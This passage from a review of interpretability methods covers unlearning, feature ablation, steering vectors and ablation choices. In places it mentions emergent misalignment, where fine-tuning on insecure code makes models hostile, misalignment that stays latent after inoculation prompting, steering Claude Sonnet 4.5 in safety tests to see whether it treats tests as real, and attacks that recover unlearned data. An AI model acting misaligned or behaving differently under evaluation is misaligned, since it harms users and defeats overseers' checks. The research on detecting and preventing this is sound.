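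Guo and colleagues found less difference when they changed the sport of every basketball player, or of everyone in another sport. The retraining test was informative only for the individual athletes. Still, the result for those athletes is hard to explain if location doesn't matter. The better location for the sports facts came from probes, which give only associational evidence. The probes were useful because earlier research had proposed separate stages of lookup and extraction, and a rise in the probe's accuracy shows roughly where the first stage happens. The causal effect on the answer didn't distinguish the stages.

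Nobody knows for certain where an ordinary model stores a fact, so Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, chose the location themselves. They trained models with one and seven billion weights on the email addresses, phone numbers and other details of invented people. They divided these people into six groups and let each group's details update only its own randomly chosen 5 per cent of the eligible weights. Existing unlearning methods did well when judged by the models' outputs, but they were highly imprecise about which weights they changed, and attacks could recover the details. Given the true location, even a simple method erased the details thoroughly and resisted those attacks.

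This shows that knowing the right location helps, but not that ordinary training confines facts so neatly or that any current method can find them. Boglioni and colleagues cite Hase and colleagues, and 2025 work by Lee and others, as evidence that unlearning can succeed without targeting the weights that localisation methods select.

Other researchers now look for storage separately from causal involvement. *Weight Patching* (2026) uses activation patching only as a secondary tool, to find where a signal flows after the weights write it. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) chooses which layers to edit by combining causal tracing with tests that transplant weights. It reports that those layers were important for making a model forget particular people without needing examples of what it should retain. Weights that store the right fact may also store others. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral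 Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and unlearning methods fixed and varied only the model. With all three methods, models that kept their knowledge more separate lost less of what they were supposed to retain.

### Removing a misleading cue

The case for localisation is stronger when the aim is to stop a model from using a particular kind of information. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. They then tried to make it rely on profession instead, without showing it labelled biographies of female professors or male nurses.

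Their method, SHIFT, starts by estimating how the classifier's performance would change if each sparse autoencoder feature were set to zero. This produced a circuit of 67 features. The researchers then looked at the texts that activated each feature and the words it promoted, judged 55 irrelevant to profession, and set those to zero. As an optional last step, they retrained the classifier on the same biased data. The table gives accuracy in per cent on a balanced test set. For gender, 50 is chance. The last column gives accuracy for the combination of gender and profession that the classifier handled worst.

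| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Classifying by similarity to named concepts | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Removing the 55 features that most affect gender accuracy | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Removing 55 neurons chosen in the same way | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
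| Training on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

SHIFT with retraining came close to the classifier trained on balanced data. Estimated effects narrowed a huge number of features to 67, and people decided which of those to remove. Their judgement mattered because features for profession also affect the output. Removing the features people chose worked better on the worst group than removing those with the largest effect on gender accuracy, even though the second method used balanced labels. None of the methods in the table deletes pronouns and first names from the biographies, which would be an easy alternative for anyone who already suspected that the classifier relied on gender.

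Localisation probably helped here because Marks and colleagues estimated the effect of setting features to zero and then made that same kind of edit. By contrast, causal tracing restores an activation in a noisy run, while ROME writes a new association into the weights.

Better features can improve the result further. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) used autoencoders specialised for the subject matter, which raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 76.0 to 88.5 per cent without retraining. However, it chose the features by their effect on gender accuracy in the balanced data, and the original method was meant to work without that data.

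### Changing what fine-tuning teaches

Fine-tuning a chat model on insecure computer code can make it express hostile or harmful views on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In 2025, Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning to prevent such side effects. It identifies directions that stand for unwanted concepts and removes them from the activations during training. For a direction d of length 1,

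h → h − (h · d)d.

Training can't reduce the model's errors by using that direction, so any reduction has to come from other changes to the model. The developer then switches the ablation off and tests the model without it. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that the method reduced misalignment from training on insecure code about tenfold in a Qwen model with 32 billion weights and about sixfold in a Mistral model with 24 billion.

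Developers have simpler options. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples, and the models were then much less misaligned when tested without it. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), this approach reduced misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from roughly 20 to 3 per cent, but the misaligned behaviour remains latent. The paper recommends stopping training early, which requires no access to the model's internals, and notes that concept ablation needs people to interpret features in each new model. These results come from different models, so they don't establish which method is best.

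Researchers can also use localisation to choose which weights to train. *CircuitKIT* (2026) fine-tuned the 30 per cent of weights that circuit methods rated most important, and compared this with training an equally large random selection. Over 16 combinations of model and method, the mean difference in accuracy was −0.001. Both selections damaged the model's general text prediction much less than training all the weights did, so without the random comparison, a researcher could easily have credited the circuit. An image-recognition study, *Adaptation Circuits for Compute-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026), found more support for localisation. Training the heads and neuron blocks with the highest attribution scores gave better accuracy than six other fine-tuning methods at every checkpoint compared, up to 35 passes through the data. When each method was stopped at its best point, the most accurate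 alternative was within 0.1 points, so the main benefit was faster learning.

### When a location supports an edit

Localisation is better evidence for an edit when the localisation test makes the same kind of change as the edit. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) planted a behaviour in a known set of units. Removing those units eliminated the behaviour on every held-out prompt, but keeping only those units reproduced it in just two of eleven models. An engineer who wants to suppress a behaviour should therefore test removing the component in an otherwise normal run, and one who wants to produce it should test whether activating the component is enough.

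The test should include all the engineer's planned changes together, because another component may take over the function of one that is changed. This happened when Wang and colleagues removed GPT-2 small's Name Mover heads.

If the aim is to erase information, there should be evidence that the edited weights store the information rather than pass it on, and that it doesn't return when someone changes the form of the question or retrains the model on related facts. A large effect on the answer isn't enough to show either. If the aim is only to change the answer, editing a component that normally plays no part in producing it may work just as well.

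The engineer also needs to know what else the component does, which requires measuring how the edit affects similar inputs and general abilities. She should also try edits of the same size, optimised with the same care, at several randomly chosen locations. If those edits work equally well, she can still use her original edit, but its success did not depend on finding the location.

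## Do measured effects hold on new inputs and in normal operation?

Testing an edit shows only what it did on the prompts tested. The intervention may have produced activations that never occur in normal operation, in which case the result reflects the intervention more than the network's usual workings. The effect may also be absent on the prompts that users send. An intervention can have either problem without the other. Strong steering might work on every prompt while producing very unnatural activations, and a swap between two similar prompts might keep the activations close to normal but work only on prompts like those.

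### Activations that no input produces

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that even swapping one natural value for another can produce an unnatural combination. Suppose that the activations of two neurons always lie within a circle of radius 1 around the origin. One input produces (1, 0) and another produces (0, 1). Copying the first neuron's value from the first run into the second gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from the origin. Among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the neurons' axes contains the result of every such swap. Natural activations would fill a box only if each neuron could take any of its values regardless of the others' values, which is unlikely in a trained network.

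Grant and colleagues then tested three common methods on language models: adding the difference between two averages, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping directions found by distributed alignment search. They compared altered activations with natural ones by the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance the points of one set must move to turn it into the other. They used the distance between two samples of natural activations as a baseline, and all three methods exceeded it. Some of these differences have no effect on what the network does next, so Grant and colleagues don't conclude that the methods are invalid.

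If the next layer computes only a₁ + a₂, for instance, adding 3 to a₁ and subtracting 3 from a₂ doesn't change the layer's output, however unusual the new values are. Claims about the output would still hold, but the change would matter for a claim about how much a₁ contributes to the sum.

Other differences open a route that the network doesn't normally use, like the dormant path in the earlier section on swaps. Grant and colleagues give an example with four activations and three neurons:

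n₁ = max(0, 0.75a₁ + 0.25a₂ + 0.5a₄ − 0.5)

n₂ = max(0, a₂ − 0.5)

n₃ = max(0, a₁ + a₂ − a₃ − a₄)

The network outputs A if the neurons' total is above zero and B otherwise. Each class has two natural inputs. Subtracting the class B average from the class A average gives the steering vector (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Activations | n₁ | n₂ | n₃ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
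| Second A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| First B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Second B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B, steered: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B, steered: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Steering changes both B answers to A. On the first B input, it does so entirely through n₃, which is inactive on every natural input. Someone who saw only the outputs would probably conclude that the vector produces A through the network's usual mechanism.

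When Grant and colleagues move the steered activations to the nearest point between the two natural A's, the network no longer outputs A. They take this to confirm that the unnatural activations had caused the change. But that point, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), is halfway between the two A's, and no input produces it either. The change to the second B input also fails this check, even though it went through n₁, a neuron that the network does use for A. An activation that lies between natural ones evidently need not behave like them.

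An unnatural activation can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. Suppose the network can give a third answer, C, and chooses the answer with the highest score, with ties going to A. The scores are n₁ + n₂ + 0.5n₃ for A, 0.25 for B and n₃ + c − 1 for C, where c depends on the context. When c is 0, the network answers A on the steered first B input, as intended. When c is 1, the score for C is 0.5, so the network answers C, although it would have answered B without steering. Ruling out all such effects would require testing every context, which is impossible in practice. Grant and colleagues recommend that researchers report how unnatural their altered activations are and test their interventions in varied contexts.

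### Keeping swaps closer to natural activations

Grant and colleagues also propose a remedy for distributed alignment search. In the earlier example of a network that adds three numbers, S1 held the sum of the first two. A swap that sets S1 to 9 in a run where the third number is 5 should produce activations like those on [4, 5, 5] or [2, 7, 5], where these values occur naturally. The remedy averages such natural activations and penalises the search for straying from the average:

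total loss = error in the predicted output + ε × distance from the natural average.

In a language model with seven billion weights, small values of ε reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering the accuracy of the swaps. The researchers also tried a version that used only the penalty, applied only to the directions holding the algorithm's variables. On a small network trained on artificial data with ten classes, this version reduced the distance to 0.007, from 0.032 with the ordinary method. Swap accuracy was above 99 per cent with both methods, so the difference was not visible from accuracy alone. But the penalised version did better when the researchers learned directions on one group of classes and tested them on another. In a regression, the distance during training explained 73 per cent of the variation in accuracy on the new classes.

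This is encouraging, but the improvement on new classes has been shown only on artificial data. The penalty also discourages harmless differences along with harmful ones, and Grant and colleagues warn that a small distance doesn't rule out a hidden route. The penalty's target is an average of natural activations, which, like the halfway point above, may not behave like any of them.

### What to put in place of an activation

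Ablation raises the same problem, because removing a component's contribution means replacing it with another value. For example, a component might produce 10 on half of all inputs and 12 on the rest.

| Ablation | Replacement | Does the value occur naturally? | What the ablation removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | No | Everything the component contributes |
| Mean | 11 | No | Only what varies between inputs |
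| Resampling | 10 or 12, taken from another input | Yes, though perhaps not alongside the other activations in this run | Only what varies between inputs |

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested how much the choice of ablation method affects the score of the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. The circuit had kept 87 per cent of the network's logit difference when Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of heads outside it with averages. Resampling gave lower scores than averages did, and so did ablating at every position in the text instead of only at the positions specified in the circuit's description. Ablating the connections outside the circuit, rather than whole heads, raised scores substantially. The version closest to the original hypothesis ablated connections at the specified positions, and its median score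 was well over 100 per cent.

A circuit's score also depends on how it is averaged across prompts. Suppose the network's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the network's gives 80 per cent. Averaging the percentages for each prompt (50 and 200) gives 125 per cent. The second method also gave much higher scores for the real circuit, where prompts varied so widely that a few scored tens of thousands of per cent. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit reproduces the network's behaviour on average but not on many single prompts. An engineer who needs an edit to work every time should therefore look at the spread of scores as well as the mean.

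The choice of ablation partly determines which task the circuit has to perform, so Miller and colleagues don't name one ablation as correct. Their example is a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that computes what share of the characters so far are x's. One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Setting the connection to zero destroys this information, so the circuit has to include the connection. Resampling replaces the information with an identical copy, so the circuit can leave the connection out. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had seemed to miss part of the true circuit in such models, but they used resampling while the supposed true circuit assumed zero ablation. Once Miller and colleagues made the ablations consistent and had all the methods work on connections, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

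If an engineer plans to delete a head, zero ablation makes exactly that change, so it doesn't matter that the head never outputs zero in normal operation. If she wants to find the heads that distinguish one name from another, zero ablation will also pick out heads that help determine whether the model should output a name at all. Replacing a head's output with an average or resampled value works better for that purpose.

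### Steering that reverses on some inputs

Even an intervention that resembles normal operation may work only on certain prompts. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), Tan, Chanin and colleagues tested steering on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about traits such as sycophancy. They built a vector for each trait from the average difference between activations on answers that showed the trait and on answers that didn't. They added the vector at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a line to the model's preference for the answer that showed the trait at each strength. The slope is positive if steering worked as intended and negative if it had the opposite effect.

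Earlier studies had mostly reported averages, but Tan and colleagues looked at single questions. The slopes varied widely for every trait, and for several traits almost half were negative. Steering worked better for some traits when the intended answer was option B, and for others when it was option A, although the researchers had randomised the labels before building the vectors. This trivial bias explained much of the variation in slopes for some traits but little for others.

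They then added instructions to the prompts that encouraged or discouraged the trait. Traits that were easy to steer with the original prompts generally remained easy to steer (the rank correlation was 0.89 for Llama-2-7b and 0.69 for Qwen-1.5-14b), but steering worked less well on average. Vectors tended to carry over better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both kinds of prompt, though the relationship was weak. This pattern is inconvenient for developers, who usually want to steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do. The study covered only multiple-choice questions and two models that are now old.

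Later work has looked for warning signs that a vector will be unreliable. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) studied 36 of these question sets with a Llama-2 model and found that steering was more reliable when the differences behind a vector pointed in similar directions. For example, the differences (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have the same average, (1, 0), as the differences (1, 2) and (1, −2), but this average approximates the individual differences well only in the first pair. Steering was also more reliable when activations with and without the trait were well separated along the vector. Braun suggests that steering fails when no single direction approximates how the model represents the trait. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that simple measures of separation also correlate with steerability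 in several families of models, even after accounting for major confounders.

An engineer can calculate these measures before steering anything, so they are useful for deciding which traits to try to steer. They are less useful for choosing between methods. The probes in AxBench separated examples of a concept from non-examples very well, yet they were among the worst methods for steering. A high score for a trait also doesn't identify the prompts on which its vector will have the opposite of the intended effect.

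Edits to a model's weights can be just as fragile. A 2023 study by Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues provided the evidence, mentioned earlier, that edits can fail on paraphrases. Joshi and colleagues also cite it for the finding that several edits to one model don't combine as separate tests of each would suggest. ROME's success on 96 per cent of paraphrases is consistent with both findings, because it was measured on one benchmark's paraphrases and with one edit at a time.

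The prompts chosen for an experiment can also make an assumption look safer than it is. In their study of gender bias, Vig and colleagues found little interaction between components and assumed there was none. Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain that the prompts in each pair differed by only one pronoun, which left little room for interaction. Similarly, in the indirect-object task, the correlation between the noising and denoising rankings was 0.92 with swapped names but 0.51 with three unrelated names.

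### Carrying an effect over to new prompts

Epidemiologists face this problem whenever they apply a result to a different group of people. Vaidyanathan and colleagues mention a study in which alcohol appeared to promote infection with the bacterium *H. pylori* in younger people and prevent it in older people. The average effect would therefore depend on the ages of the people studied. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed the theory of transportability, which specifies when a causal effect measured in one population can be applied to another.

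In the simplest case, a single variable z, such as age group or type of prompt, captures every relevant difference between the two populations. Then

effect in the new population = Σ (effect within z) × (share of z in the new population),

where the sum runs over all values of z. Suppose an intervention succeeds on 90 per cent of short prompts and 20 per cent of long ones.

| Mix of prompts | Calculation | Overall success |
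|---|---|---|
| 80% short, 20% long | 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 | 76% |
| 20% short, 80% long | 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 | 34% |

A developer who tested the intervention on the first mix of prompts and released the model to users whose prompts follow the second would see the success rate fall by more than half, even though the intervention works as well as before on each type of prompt. If she knows the new mix, she can predict the fall. She can also calculate that at least 43 per cent of prompts must be short for the intervention to succeed at least half the time.

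The calculation requires tests on every type of prompt that the new users send. It also requires that z be something the intervention doesn't change, such as the length of the prompt rather than the length of the reply. The hardest requirement to meet is that z include every property of the prompts that affects the success rate and differs between the two mixes. Suppose two-thirds of the long test prompts were in English, and the intervention succeeds on 30 per cent of long prompts in English but never on long prompts in other languages. The measured success rate on long prompts is then 20 per cent, as before. But if the new users write all their long prompts in other languages, the true success rate on the second mix is 18 per cent, not 34.

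This requirement is very hard to verify for language models. Nobody has a complete list of the prompt features that can alter an intervention's effect, and few people would have thought to include whether the intended answer was labelled A or B. Even ten yes-or-no features divide prompts into 1,024 types, many of which may never appear in the tests. The mix of prompts also changes as users find new tasks or try to get round an intervention. Data can help identify z. For example, Li and colleagues sorted prompts by whether a swap succeeded and trained classifiers to recognise the successful group. But those classifiers can miss a feature that never varied in their training data.

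Developers have an advantage over epidemiologists because they can run the intervention on a sample of the new prompts and measure its effect without the formula. The formula is useful when they know roughly what users will send but don't yet have the prompts, or when checking the outputs takes a lot of human labour.

Joshi and colleagues say that interpretability research has largely not adopted these tools. They regard the failures of model editing as predictable consequences of unexamined assumptions about transport. However, they list as an open question whether such criteria can predict in advance which prompts an edit will work on.

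### When an unnatural change is good enough

A steering vector may produce activations that no input produces. If the steered model still flatters users less on thousands of realistic prompts and does no worse at anything else the developer measures, she has little reason to reject the vector for being unnatural. Grant and colleagues accept that a large enough set of intervention tests can be sufficient for many practical projects, but they think unnatural activations are an obstacle to fully understanding a network.

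This reply works when the goal is to change a model, because the developer will release the model with the same steering she tested. The tests have to resemble the model's eventual use, including its varied contexts, as in the dispute over proxy tasks.

An effect that steering produces through a normally inactive route doesn't help predict what an unaltered model will do. In the small network with answers A and B, steering activates n₃, but ordinary A inputs never do. Nor does such an effect help justify a decision that an unaltered model has already made. An applicant who wants to know what her refusal depended on learns little from a route that was inactive when the model processed her form.

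The reply also doesn't apply when researchers alter a model only to learn about the original. Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 during safety tests for this purpose, so it matters whether the steered activations resembled those that occur when the model represents a situation as real.
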